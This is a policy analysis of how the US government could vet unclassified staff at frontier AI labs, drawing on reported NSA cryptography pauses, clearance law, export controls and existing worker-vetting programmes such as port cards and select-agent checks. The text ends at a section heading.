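Reports of a pause came from several newsrooms within a week. According to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), The Information first reported that OpenAI was keeping its AI away from the mathematics of code-breaking. The New York Times then reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both stopped such research at the NSA's request. Reuters' sources said Google had also nearly halted its cryptography research in November. One source said Anthropic had been on hold since October.

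Reuters' sources said that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request, but VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all of them had. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed part of the background in a joint statement. They said that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and that the companies were restricting customers' ability to look for more. They added that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect new standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

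OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that encryption was "a little bit of special case" and that the government was right to decide how such research proceeds and who sees the results. He did not extend that support to government control of the rest of a lab's work.

### The critics

Much of the reaction was hostile. In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, Geller (2026) reported that major industry figures and independent experts insisted controls would hurt national security. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, at a time when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American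 ones.

If those estimates are right, the NSA could not keep such discoveries out of foreign hands for long by restricting American researchers. But the restrictions might give banks and governments a few months to replace weak encryption, which could matter a great deal. Soghoian's point is therefore a much stronger objection to a permanent clearance rule than to a short pause.

Castro (2026) raises a different objection in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Researchers who look for flaws also help to fix them, so limiting their work could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Cleared staff could continue the research under a clearance rule, but the best person to spot a flaw may be a foreigner who cannot get a clearance.

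### The NSA's reply

The NSA answered on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It said it was collaborating with the labs against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, 2026). The collaboration would let companies develop their technology "at full speed with confidence", according to *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (The Straits Times, 2026).

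This is the closest thing to public evidence that the partnerships in section 4(c) exist. The word "people" suggests that the NSA sees lab employees as targets for foreign spies. An agency with that view might well help to vet them, but it might equally warn them about approaches from spies, which requires no investigation. The quoted parts of the statement don't mention section 4(c), vetting or clearances.

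*NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA denied only that it was slowing technology down, and did not say whether it had asked firms to pause or narrow their cryptography research. An agency that believed clearances make research safer without slowing it could issue the same statement while still planning to require them.

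## What does a clearance mean when nothing is classified?

Clearances now control access to the government's secrets and don't affect whether someone may open a file that belongs to their employer. The clearance rule that the NSA was reportedly considering for cryptography would instead make government approval a condition of doing certain research at a private company.

An agency's decision to clear or refuse researchers at a frontier lab would not by itself change who can copy the model weights. A refusal would remove someone's access only if the lab acted on it, by choice or because a law required it to.

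### What the government can classify

Officials usually cannot classify a commercial AI model, because the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) requires that the government own, produce, commission or control the information. The subject matter is rarely an obstacle, since the order covers scientific and technological matters that relate to national security, the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems, and cryptology. A frontier model could fit several of these categories, and the labs' code-breaking research fits the last one almost exactly.

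Buying access to a lab's model makes the Pentagon a customer, as buying office software does, and does not make the weights government property. If the Pentagon instead pays the lab to build a special version, perhaps one trained on intelligence reports, the lab has produced that version for the government. Officials can then classify it while the commercial model stays unclassified, even if the two are mostly identical.

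"Control" is the vaguest part of the test, because the 2009 order does not define it. Its 1995 predecessor defined control as the authority of the agency that originated the information, or of that agency's successor, to regulate access to it. Under that definition, an agency could not gain control of a lab's weights just by regulating who may use them, because the lab originated them. Under the current order, an official could argue that such regulation amounts to control, but the legal basis would be uncertain. Officials must also leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about the need to classify it. They may not classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security, or classify anything to restrain competition.

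The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which the Atomic Energy Act can make secret from the moment someone creates it. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* considers whether that secrecy could extend to a model able to reveal such information.

### The need for access

The White House's *Executive Order 12968* (1995) governs who may hold a clearance. Section 2.1 allows agencies to request or grant eligibility only on the basis of "a demonstrated, foreseeable need for access", and prohibits requesting or approving it "in excess of actual requirements". Under the order's definition, a person must require classified information to perform, or help with, "a lawful and authorized governmental function", which does not include training a commercial chatbot. Under the 2009 order, agencies must establish the need before they begin the clearance process. The word "foreseeable" does allow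 for work that has not started, such as a classified contract that a lab is about to begin.

Section 2.1 has an exception for agencies that require every employee to be eligible for a clearance. The exception covers only agencies, so a lab could not use it by writing the same requirement into its employment contracts. The order covers lab staff only if they work for an agency's contractor, licensee, certificate holder or grantee, or if an agency head decides that they act on the agency's behalf. An agency head could perhaps stretch that last category to include researchers who advise the government, but the researchers would still need a reason to see classified information.

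Agencies also may not grant a clearance solely to help someone move around a controlled building. For a person who might come across secrets by accident, such as an electrician, an agency can run whatever investigation it thinks appropriate and then approve or refuse entry without granting a clearance. A lab would want something much closer to this than to a clearance.

The order authorises agencies such as the FBI to investigate people in the United States at the request of a foreign government, for that government's own security programme and with the person's consent. A British ministry hiring someone in Boston, for example, can ask the FBI to investigate them. The order has no matching clause for companies, so an AI lab would need some other legal basis for the same request.

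Presidents issued both orders, so a president could rewrite them without Congress to let agencies clear lab staff who have no classified work. But those clearances would still apply only to government secrets, and the lab would still decide who could access its weights.

### What could give a vetting result force?

In the simplest case, the lab's own access policy gives a clearance its meaning. A lab can bar anyone without a favourable result from handling the weights, and switch off the permissions of anyone who fails. Switching off permissions can also bring in criminal law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to open a file does not break the federal computer fraud law by opening it for a bad reason. Someone who gets around a block after losing permission is in a much worse legal position. A failed check therefore matters legally if it leads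 to a technical block, but not if it only leads to a warning in a personnel file. The lab can, however, waive its policy for a star researcher, and the government would have no grounds to object.

A contract can take away some of that discretion. Agencies already use contracts to protect controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. A standard clause in Pentagon contracts requires companies that hold such information to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and follow a federal security standard, which includes screening people before they can use systems that hold it. Nobody needs a clearance to handle the information, but a company that falsely claims to comply can face a fraud suit.

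An agency could write a similar clause requiring government vetting for anyone who can alter a model it uses. In the June memorandum, the White House told agencies to use contract clauses or other means to stop companies from disabling or materially changing AI systems the military depends on unless the government knows and approves. A clause about staff would not be a large step from there. But it would bind the company and not the researcher, so the agency's remedy for a breach would be to end the contract or sue the lab. It would also tend to cover only the model the agency had bought, not the next one in training.

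A lab might also accept limits on its staff in an agreement that involves no sale. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes a reported framework for government review of unreleased models. Submitted models would be kept for 30 days in high-security environments with detailed access logs and limited employee access. If Fortune is right that this means the company's own employees, a lab that signed up would be agreeing to restrict its own staff's access for a month. The article does not suggest that a background check would decide who kept access.

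#### Export licences

Export law has already kept people away from a private model. In the ordinary process, as Just Security describes it, a company applies for a separate licence for each foreign employee. The application includes the employee's résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will reach people who should not have it. The employee cannot do the controlled work until the licence is granted. Officials can approve the application on condition that the company follows a technology control plan, and the Commerce Department looks for personnel screening in such a plan. The screening then has legal force, because a company that drops it may breach its licence.

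Commerce took a much cruder approach with Anthropic in June. It used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly about chip exports to China, but never one this broad. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

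Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts that a second letter, on 26 June, exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but not from the one for Fable 5. The Fable 5 requirement stayed in place for four more days. Lutnick had concluded that there were appropriate safeguards against diversion, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. The passages Axios quotes exempt the employees as a group and mention no individual checks.

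The legal basis was also shaky. The law firm Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 saying that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators did not think it already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the letter. These doubts mostly concern people who use a model online. They are probably weaker for an employee who can copy the weights, since handing over the file looks much more like an ordinary export of technology.

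Yet there is no longer a published export category for the weights themselves. The Biden administration created one in January 2025 as part of a rule that the GAO, Congress's audit office, described as requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced models. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. The rule still stayed legally in effect, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) explained after a GAO decision on the point. Commerce removed the category in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Any new licence requirement for a lab's weights would probably need another letter or a new rule.

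Even a lawful letter that names existing products doesn't protect a lab's newer models, and the most valuable model is often one the government has not heard of. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, noted that the controls on Mythos 5 would have left foreign employees free to use a hypothetical "Mythos 5.5" with stronger hacking abilities. It cited reports that a real successor finished training in late June and faced no export controls.

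#### A statute

Congress could require vetting for every employee at every AI lab, whatever their nationality. It has required government checks for some port and laboratory workers, and it has protected airline security plans, which are private documents that resemble an AI lab's secrets in some ways.

An airline writes its own security plan, which is not normally classified but counts as "sensitive security information" under rules that Congress told the Transportation Security Administration to write. People who hold such information may share it only with those who need it, must report leaks, and can face civil fines if they break the rules. The agency may also require a background check for access. A company's unclassified documents can therefore come with a legal duty of secrecy and a government vetting requirement, without anyone needing a clearance.

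No equivalent law exists for model weights. Writing one would be harder than copying the airline rules, because Congress would have to decide which models were dangerous enough to cover, and the answer might change every few months. But such a law would directly address the problem that clearances don't.

### One theft under three sets of rules

Suppose a researcher, a US citizen, copies a model's weights onto a personal drive and takes them home to use in a start-up. In the first case, the lab built the model for the Pentagon, which classified the weights as Secret, and the researcher holds a clearance. In the second, the weights are an ordinary commercial secret and the researcher has passed a voluntary check that the government helped the lab run. The third is like the second, except that a hypothetical act of Congress requires federal approval for anyone who handles the weights. The table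 gives the maximum prison terms for each case under federal law.

| | Classified contract | Voluntary vetting | Vetting required by statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose rules does the researcher break? | The government's, including a signed nondisclosure agreement, and the lab's | The lab's | The lab's, and any duty of secrecy in the new law |
| Taking the weights for a start-up | 10 years per count for wilfully keeping or passing on national defence information; 5 years for knowingly removing classified material | 10 years per count for trade secret theft | 10 years per count for trade secret theft, plus any new offence |
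| Taking them to help a foreign government | Life for delivering them, or death in narrow cases | 15 years per count for economic espionage | 15 years per count for economic espionage, plus any new offence |
| Losing them through carelessness | Loss of access or other sanctions; 10 years if grossly negligent | Discipline by the lab | Discipline by the lab, plus any penalty in the new law |
| Effect on future access | Probable loss of the clearance | Up to each lab | Loss of approval, perhaps at every lab the law covers |

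The heaviest penalties in the first column come from the Espionage Act of 1917, which is older than the modern classification system and refers to information "relating to the national defense". In theory a prosecutor could try to apply it to unclassified weights, but courts have looked for information that the government itself keeps closely held, so the Act would be hard to apply to a company's commercial product.

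The charges for stealing a file depend on whether the file is classified, not on whether the thief holds a clearance. A researcher who is cleared to work on the Pentagon's classified model but steals the lab's commercial one would be charged under the laws that cover unclassified material. Clearing a lab's whole staff would therefore not change the maximum penalty for stealing its commercial weights.

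Passing the voluntary check does not add to the charges either, because the researcher has promised the government nothing. But knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material during the check can bring up to five years in prison, even though the check is voluntary. Export law could also apply if the researcher sent the weights abroad when doing so required a licence, and a wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison.

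If the imaginary statute regulated only who may have access, an approved researcher who stole the weights would commit no additional crime. Its penalties would fall mainly on a lab that let in someone without approval. The statute might still be worth having, since it would stop a lab from ignoring an unfavourable vetting result. To increase the penalty for the theft itself, Congress would also have to forbid copying or disclosure.

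Maximum terms are only a rough guide to actual sentences. Linwei Ding, convicted on seven trade secret counts that each carried up to ten years, was sentenced to a day less than one year. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard member who posted classified documents in an online chat group, was sentenced to 15 years in 2024. The cases differ in too many ways to show how much classification alone adds to a sentence. Still, someone deciding whether to steal a lab's model weights could reasonably take the difference into account.

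### Would clearing people help anyway?

Someone who favours clearances might accept all this but answer that the legal effect doesn't matter, because an investigation reveals debts and foreign ties, and people who know the government is watching may behave better.

An applicant for a clearance who is secretly taking foreign money must admit it, lie on a federal form or withdraw. Adjudicators' guidelines also count mishandling an employer's proprietary information against a clearance holder, so a researcher caught stealing commercial model weights could lose the clearance too. That is a real deterrent for anyone who wants a career in defence work, but a weak one for someone who expects to get rich from the stolen weights and already risks prison. Holding a Top Secret clearance did not stop Jack Teixeira from leaking classified documents.

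The claim that clearances inform labs about their staff is weaker, because the details go to the government. Under the White House's 1995 order, clearance holders must consent to let the government see certain financial and foreign travel records when particular suspicions arise. The agency that obtains those records may pass them only to other agencies that meet the order's conditions, including the Justice Department. The lab would mostly learn whether a person was eligible for a clearance.

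A missing clearance does not necessarily mean that someone is a security risk. They may not be a citizen, or their classified project may have ended, and with it their need for access. Adjudicators must also resolve any doubt in favour of national security, so they will sometimes refuse people who have done nothing wrong. A lab that treated a missing clearance as a warning sign would suspect most of its foreign researchers and many harmless Americans.

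The government sometimes uses clearances as a general test of character. Open Casebook, a collection of online law textbooks, says they have become "suitability" filters for presidential appointees, with investigations that probe many areas only tangentially related to classified information. This is decent evidence that officials find the process informative. But the same text calls clearance decisions often opaque and discretionary, which would make them harder for a private employer to interpret. Appointees also work for the government, which can act on what it finds. The 1995 order formally separates eligibility for secrets from hiring decisions, so a lab that used a clearance as a hiring test would be drawing a conclusion that the adjudicator was not asked to reach.

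Nearly all the benefit in this argument comes from the investigation and the later checks. An agency with the right legal authority could run both without granting a clearance, and could include the many foreign researchers who can't get an ordinary clearance.

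## How does the government already vet private workers without clearances?

Federal agencies already check several million private workers who never see classified information. In December 2025 about 2.3 million people held the card that lets workers enter secure parts of American ports unescorted, and 1.2 million drivers had federal approval to haul hazardous materials. Other programmes cover airport staff and scientists who handle dangerous pathogens, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has similar rules for people who work unescorted in nuclear plants. Most of these programmes lead to an access authorisation, government permission to reach regulated places, materials or unclassified information.

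The pathogen programme is the closest match for a frontier lab. It covers researchers at universities and companies, admits many foreign nationals, and lets the government refuse anyone it suspects of working for a foreign power. The port card is a poorer match, but researchers and auditors have studied it much more closely, so it offers better evidence of how large-scale vetting turns out.

### How a port worker gets a card

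Congress created the Transportation Worker Identification Credential in 2002, in the maritime security law passed after the September 11 attacks. Under the U.S. Code's *Transportation worker identification credentials*, a person may enter a secure area of a port or ship only if they hold this credential or are with someone who does.

A crane operator who needs a transportation worker's ID card applies to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). As GAO's *Transportation Worker Identification Credential* (2026) explains, she must prove her identity and her citizenship or immigration status, and give her fingerprints. The fee was $125.25 in August, according to the National Security Law Firm (2026). The TSA then searches criminal, immigration and terrorism databases. It doesn't interview her former colleagues or review her debts, though investigators might for a security clearance.

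Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a conviction for espionage, treason, terrorism or murder disqualifies an applicant no matter how old it is. Fraud, bribery, smuggling and various other felonies disqualify her only if she was convicted within the past seven years or left prison within the past five. The TSA may also refuse her over anything in a relevant database that suggests she is a security threat. That wording could cover an intelligence file on a suspected spy, although the programme exists mainly to prevent attacks on ports.

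This check is open to citizens, permanent residents, refugees, people with asylum and holders of several temporary work visas, including the H-1B and O-1 visas that technology companies use to hire foreign engineers. Many AI researchers who could not get an ordinary security clearance could therefore pass it.

If the TSA finds a problem, it writes to the worker with its reasons. She can appeal on the grounds that the TSA has made a mistake, such as attributing someone else's conviction to her, or she can accept the record and ask for a waiver because she is no longer a danger. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for waiver of criminal offenses, immigration status, or mental capacity standards* (2022), the TSA then considers the circumstances of the offence and any restitution she has made. It cannot waive a conviction for espionage, sedition, treason or terrorism. An administrative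 law judge can review a refused waiver, but the TSA will not show the worker any classified information it relied on.

The card is normally valid for five years, and the TSA keeps checking her records throughout. If she becomes ineligible, the agency revokes the card and adds it to a public list of cancelled cards. Each terminal's operator decides whether she has business there and can add its own checks, so the card does not guarantee her entry. A lab could likewise refuse access to someone who had passed a government check.

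### Does the port card work?

Congress ordered an independent study of the card in 2016. Researchers at the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, a government-funded centre that RAND runs, visited 164 facilities in 45 port areas for the study and held 195 interviews with facility operators. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) summarised their findings for Congress in *Results from the Assessment of the Risk Mitigation Value* (2020).

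The programme gave slightly more than half of applicants a favourable decision within two days, and 99 percent of decisions took under 30 days. In 2018 the TSA took an average of 26 days to handle an appeal and 47 to handle a waiver request. About 98 percent of applicants were found eligible. The researchers could not tell how many people had not applied because they expected to fail, so the refusal rate is weak evidence of how many dangerous people the card keeps out.

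The card worked best against known or suspected terrorists who needed to enter a port regularly. It was much weaker against a person with a clean record, such as someone who had recently turned to extremism without attracting police attention. A new recruit to a foreign intelligence service would pose much the same problem.

About two-thirds of the operators interviewed also ran separate background checks on at least some workers, often because they worried more about theft, drugs or violence than about terrorism. Ports that had little control over who came in gained the most from the programme, while those that already had good security noticed less difference. If AI labs followed the same pattern, a government check would help a young company with a small security team more than it would help Google.

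The researchers could not put a value on the card's overall security benefit, but they calculated how many attacks a related rule would have to prevent to justify its cost. The rule required certain high-risk ports and one vessel to use electronic readers that compare a worker's fingerprints with those stored on the card. At $37.7 million a year, the readers would have to prevent one $2 billion bombing every 54 years, or one $7.3 billion assault by a team of terrorists every 195 years. The researchers doubted that attacks on ports were common enough for the readers to pay for themselves.

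That calculation covers the card readers, not the background checks, so it does not show that vetting port workers wastes money. It does show how hard it is to justify a security measure against a rare disaster. An AI lab could estimate what its model weights are worth, but it would still have to guess how much vetting reduces the chance of losing them.

#### Revoked cards that still open gates

GAO's audits found problems with how ports use the card. In 2011 GAO reported that its investigators got into ports with counterfeit cards and with genuine cards obtained by fraud. Its 2026 audit covered six years of Coast Guard inspections at about 3,400 facilities. Inspectors recorded 83 violations of the card rules and 888 lesser deficiencies. Card rules made up 5 percent of the inspection checklist but accounted for 38 percent of all violations.

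These numbers depend partly on inspectors, who use their discretion over what to record and, according to the Coast Guard, paid extra attention to the card in 2019. At least 99 percent of facilities received no violation notice or penalty over the card rules. The audit also found that only cruise terminals had to check cards against the cancelled list, so a guard at most other sites might admit a worker whose card the TSA had revoked. Officials at one port told GAO that a worker whose card was on the list had used his father's card instead.

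The Coast Guard also had trouble checking cards, because a 2024 change to a TSA server made its handheld readers obsolete. In May 2026, inspectors were still checking cards by eye. A lab should find checking easier, because it can switch off someone's access to its computers from one place. The government would still need to tell the lab promptly about a bad result, and that result would need to reach the people who control access.

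### The FBI check for pathogen researchers

The pathogen programme covers "select agents", the dangerous organisms and toxins on a federal list that includes anthrax and the Ebola virus. Under a 2002 law, a laboratory needs approval from the Department of Health and Human Services or the Department of Agriculture before giving anyone access to them, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005). The department decides after the FBI carries out a security risk assessment. The requirement applies to private companies and universities as well as government laboratories.

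The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* lists the steps. The laboratory first tells the department that a researcher has a legitimate need for access. The researcher then receives an identifying number, fills in an FBI form and gives fingerprints. A designated official at the laboratory reviews and signs the form, and the laboratory sends everything to an FBI unit in West Virginia.

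The unit's searches go well beyond a commercial background check. The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) lists criminal and immigration records, terrorist watch lists, military and veterans' mental health records, Canadian police data and classified FBI databases. The government can therefore use secret files to vet a private scientist who has no security clearance, without showing them to the scientist or the laboratory.

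According to the statute on FindLaw, FBI officials search the databases for the "sole purpose" of finding out whether the person falls into one of the listed categories. They are not supposed to form a general opinion of the researcher's character, the way an adjudicator does for a security clearance.

#### Who fails

The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* lists the categories of people who are automatically refused. They include anyone convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, fugitives, illegal drug users and anyone a court has committed to a mental institution. Foreigners who are in the country unlawfully are also barred. Nationals of countries that the State Department considers sponsors of terrorism are barred unless they are permanent residents.

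Other grounds leave the decision to the department. The eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* allows it to refuse someone whom any federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of being an agent of a foreign power, even without a criminal charge or conviction. This ground comes closest of any in these programmes to what AI labs fear. It also gives the government a great deal of power over a scientist's career, since an agency's suspicion can be wrong.

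A researcher has 180 days to appeal in writing and has no access in the meantime. Under the U.S. Code, reviewing officials may consider material that the researcher has not seen, and the government may submit such material to a court. This protects the FBI's sources, but it makes a false suspicion hard to rebut.

#### Access, monitoring and moving between laboratories

Under the rules, access includes the "ability to gain possession" of a pathogen, so a maintenance worker who can get into the freezer may need approval. Anyone without approval must be escorted by an approved person or kept from the pathogen by a further barrier, such as a second lock. A similar definition at an AI lab would cover system administrators who could copy a model's weights, but not researchers who can only use the model through a restricted interface.

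Approval lasts for up to three years. During that time, the FBI continues to monitor people and can receive a notice if one of them is arrested. The FBI also enrols every foreign-born applicant, including naturalised citizens, in a DHS service that reports later matches in the department's biometric records. Naturalised citizens are therefore monitored more than citizens born in the United States.

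An approved researcher who starts work at a second institution can use the existing approval there. The new laboratory asks for the researcher's number and adds it to its own registration. AI researchers change employers often, and a similar arrangement would save them from repeating the check each time. However, a mistaken refusal would also carry over to other labs.

#### What the laboratory has to do itself

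For the most dangerous pathogens, vetting includes more than the FBI's record search. Since 2012, the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) has required laboratories that hold these pathogens to assess staff before giving them access and to keep monitoring them afterwards. A laboratory can notice behavior that never reaches a federal database, such as a colleague starting to come in alone at night.

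In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before the case could go to trial. He had continued to work with anthrax for several years after the attacks, including a period when the FBI's checks were already in force. If the FBI was right about him, its records check did not stop the attacker from working with anthrax while the FBI was looking for him.

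### How much do we know about the pathogen check's results?

The check rarely excludes anyone. By July 2024 the FBI had completed 88,536 assessments since the programme began and found 500 people to be restricted, fewer than six per thousand assessments. The share of individuals found restricted is probably somewhat higher, since many assessments were renewals. The Federal Select Agent Program reported 18 refusals in 2024 and 17 in its 2023 annual report.

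Such a low rate could mean that few dangerous people apply, that the check deters them, or that it misses them. The published totals do not separate suspected foreign agents from people with an old conviction or a recent history of drug use. That breakdown would be very useful for judging whether the same check could help AI labs. If the FBI had caught even a handful of suspected foreign agents among a few thousand scientists, the case for checking AI researchers against its files would be much stronger.

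The programme started slowly. In November 2003 the FBI had 3,855 applications waiting, 628 of them for more than 45 days, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. By June 2004 it had reduced the total to 401 and cleared the backlog. This is reassuring about a scheme of that size, but even a few months of delay might set a frontier lab back, because its competitors release new models so often.

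Some early effects on research were worse. The Scientist's *Select agent security clearance stymies research* describes a microbiologist who relied on other laboratories for samples of the fungus that causes Valley fever. Those laboratories began destroying their samples because sending them had become too burdensome. The burden came from transport and handling rules as well as background checks, so the case doesn't show the effect of vetting alone. But it shows that people may give up useful work to avoid regulation. An AI lab might similarly stop sharing a model with outside safety researchers if each of them needed federal approval.

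### Airports, trucks, chemical plants and power grids

Airport workers need a badge to enter secure areas such as the tarmac without an escort. The airport operator checks each applicant's criminal record from the past ten years against a federal list of disqualifying offences, while the TSA checks terrorist watch lists and immigration status. A similar split could suit AI labs, with the employer checking ordinary criminal records and the government searching the files it cannot share.

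The split works only if the agency doing the search can see the right files. In 2015 the DHS inspector general found that the TSA had failed to identify 73 airport workers with terrorism-related codes in government records, because the rules for sharing watch-list data did not let it see all the codes. Such a code does not prove that someone is a terrorist. But an agency that vetted AI researchers without full access to counterintelligence files could miss people whom another part of the government already suspected.

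Access to ordinary criminal records has also been a problem. In a 2011 audit of the TSA's programmes for transport workers, GAO recommended that the TSA and the FBI jointly assess the risks of the TSA's level of access to those records. In February 2026 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to give DHS access to criminal records for vetting, as far as the law allows. Three months later the TSA and the FBI were still discussing how to carry out the order.

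Drivers who haul hazardous materials go through the same security assessment as port workers, but a state issues the approval as part of their commercial driving licence. A driver who needs both credentials can sometimes reuse one assessment for the other, though not every state's computer systems support this. Overlapping credentials have long annoyed the industry. A former head of the TSA said truck drivers might have as many as 23 identification cards, according to the National Academies. A new programme for AI staff would probably do better to use an existing federal vetting service than to build another.

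Chemical plants had a programme of this kind until Congress let its legal authority expire in July 2023. High-risk plants checked workers' identities, criminal histories and right to work, and the government compared names with its terrorist watch list. The government did not promise to tell a plant about every match, because a warning might disrupt an investigation. In July 2026, GAO still described the authority as expired. The government also lost the programme's staff because of the lapse, so the Coast Guard could not test the programme's risk tool at ports. Any AI vetting scheme that depended on a temporary law could lapse in the same way, even if the threat had not changed.

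In the electricity sector, employers do nearly all the vetting. Standard CIP-004, which federal regulators enforce, covers people who can log in to important grid control systems or reach them without an escort. The company must confirm each person's identity and check seven years of criminal history, then repeat the check at least every seven years. The company sets its own criteria for refusing someone. When it dismisses an employee, it must remove their access within 24 hours.

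CIP-004 protects computer systems as well as buildings, which is important for a lab too. A similar rule for AI would be fairly easy to introduce because the government would not have to investigate anyone. But it would add little at labs that already screen their staff well, and it would give them no intelligence about foreign spies.

### The programmes compared

| Programme | Legal basis | What is checked? | Who decides? | Can a worker appeal? |
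|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port card | Maritime Transportation Security Act of 2002 | Identity, crime, terrorism links, immigration status, some mental health history | TSA; the port still controls entry | Yes, or ask for a waiver; some decisions can go to a judge |
| Pathogen research | Bioterrorism Act of 2002 and the USA PATRIOT Act | The same subjects, plus drug use, military discharge and suspected work for a foreign power | Health or agriculture department, after an FBI check | Yes, in writing within 180 days |
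| Airport badge | Federal aviation security law | Crime, terrorism links, immigration status | Airport for criminal records; TSA for security threats | Yes; the worker can also correct a wrong criminal record |
| Hazardous-materials driving | USA PATRIOT Act | The same security assessment as for the port card | TSA for security; the state issues the approval | Yes, through the same TSA process |
| Chemical plants (expired in 2023) | Chemical security law | Identity, crime, right to work, terrorism links | Plant for most checks; DHS for terrorism links | Yes, for a DHS finding, while the law was in force |
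| Electricity grid | Energy Policy Act of 2005 and CIP-004 | Identity and seven years of criminal history | Employer | Only if the employer allows it |

The pathogen check is the only one in the table that explicitly lists suspected work for a foreign power as a ground for refusal. The TSA's broader power to refuse people it considers a security threat might cover this too, but its rules do not list it explicitly.

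### Would these checks catch the people AI labs worry about?

A lab mainly fears that a foreign state will recruit or pressure one of its employees. Congress designed most of these programmes to keep out terrorists and criminals, who are more likely to appear in police records. A capable intelligence service would probably choose someone with a clean record, or approach an employee who had already passed the check.

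Linwei Ding had no disqualifying conviction when Google hired him in 2019, and China is not on the State Department's list of terrorism sponsors, so the pathogen check would have flagged him only if an agency already suspected him. Continuous arrest checks would not have helped much either, because the police had no reason to arrest him until someone discovered the theft.

Travel records might have been more useful. According to prosecutors, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make him appear to be at work while he was in China. The government could have had a record of his return to the United States, and Google had the badge log, but neither would have seen the contradiction alone. Comparing the records would have meant sharing a good deal of information about an employee nobody yet suspected, and most people who travel to China are only visiting family or doing ordinary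 business.

These programmes are better suited to catching impostors. North Korea's fake remote workers would find it much harder to appear in person, show documents and give fingerprints. The lab would then have to check that the person logging in was the one who enrolled. The port worker who borrowed his father's card got past a guard because nobody checked that the card was his.

None of the programmes in the table routinely examines whether a worker has relatives whom a foreign government could threaten. An agency could add questions about family, money and foreign contacts, but someone would have to judge the answers. The process would then be much more like a security clearance investigation, and a decision within two days would be harder to reach. The extra time might still be justified for people who can copy a lab's most valuable weights.

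Applying the pathogen rules unchanged to AI labs would also exclude the wrong people. An Iranian researcher on a work visa would fail automatically, while a Chinese researcher on the same visa would not, although AI labs have more reason to worry about espionage by China. The FBI says that marijuana use within the past year can disqualify a scientist, even where state law permits it. In San Francisco, that rule could exclude many lab staff without doing much to protect model weights.

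The better parts to borrow are the FBI's search of classified files, the separate agency that makes the decision, and the pathogen laboratory's own monitoring of its staff. But AI labs cannot simply sign up for these programs, because the pathogen law covers only people who seek access to listed organisms and toxins, and the port law covers only ships and maritime facilities. The FBI also needs authority under federal or state law to release criminal records for employment checks, so an AI lab that wanted all three parts would probably need Congress to authorize them.

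## Which agency could sponsor the vetting?

No federal agency is fully equipped to vet lab staff who do only unclassified work. The FBI and the Pentagon's background investigators know how to investigate people, and a small office in the Commerce Department is familiar with the labs, but none of them has general authority over these employees. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) comes closest because it already clears people who have no federal job or contract, but it does so to share government secrets with them rather than to protect their employers' secrets.

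The sponsor of unclassified vetting would be the agency that accepts a lab's request, arranges the investigation and is responsible for the result. A good sponsor would need legal authority over people with no classified contract, the ability to investigate them and some understanding of AI labs. It should have no competing interest in the lab.

| Agency | Authority over staff with no classified contract | Ability to investigate | Knowledge of AI labs | Competing interest |
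|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | None of its own | High | Low | Part of the Pentagon, a customer of the labs and an opponent of one |
| Department of Energy | Only for access to classified information | Moderate; relies largely on other agencies | High in its national laboratories | Uses AI models and may test them |
| NSA's AI Security Center | May help willing companies | Low for outside staff, but the NSA holds foreign intelligence | High on security | The NSA helps test models and is part of the Pentagon |
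| FBI | Only where a law provides for it | High, including counterintelligence files | Moderate | Investigates crimes; may use the labs' models |
| Director of National Intelligence | None; sets clearance policy | Low | Moderate | Oversees agencies that use AI |
| Office of Personnel Management | None; covers the federal workforce | Low since 2019 | Low | Recruits AI experts for the government |
| Department of Homeland Security | Yes, but only for access to classified information | Moderate | Moderate | Enforces immigration law; helps design model tests |
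| Commerce Department | Export licences for foreign staff | Low | High in its AI testing centre | Tests models and restricts exports |

### Investigators and rule-makers

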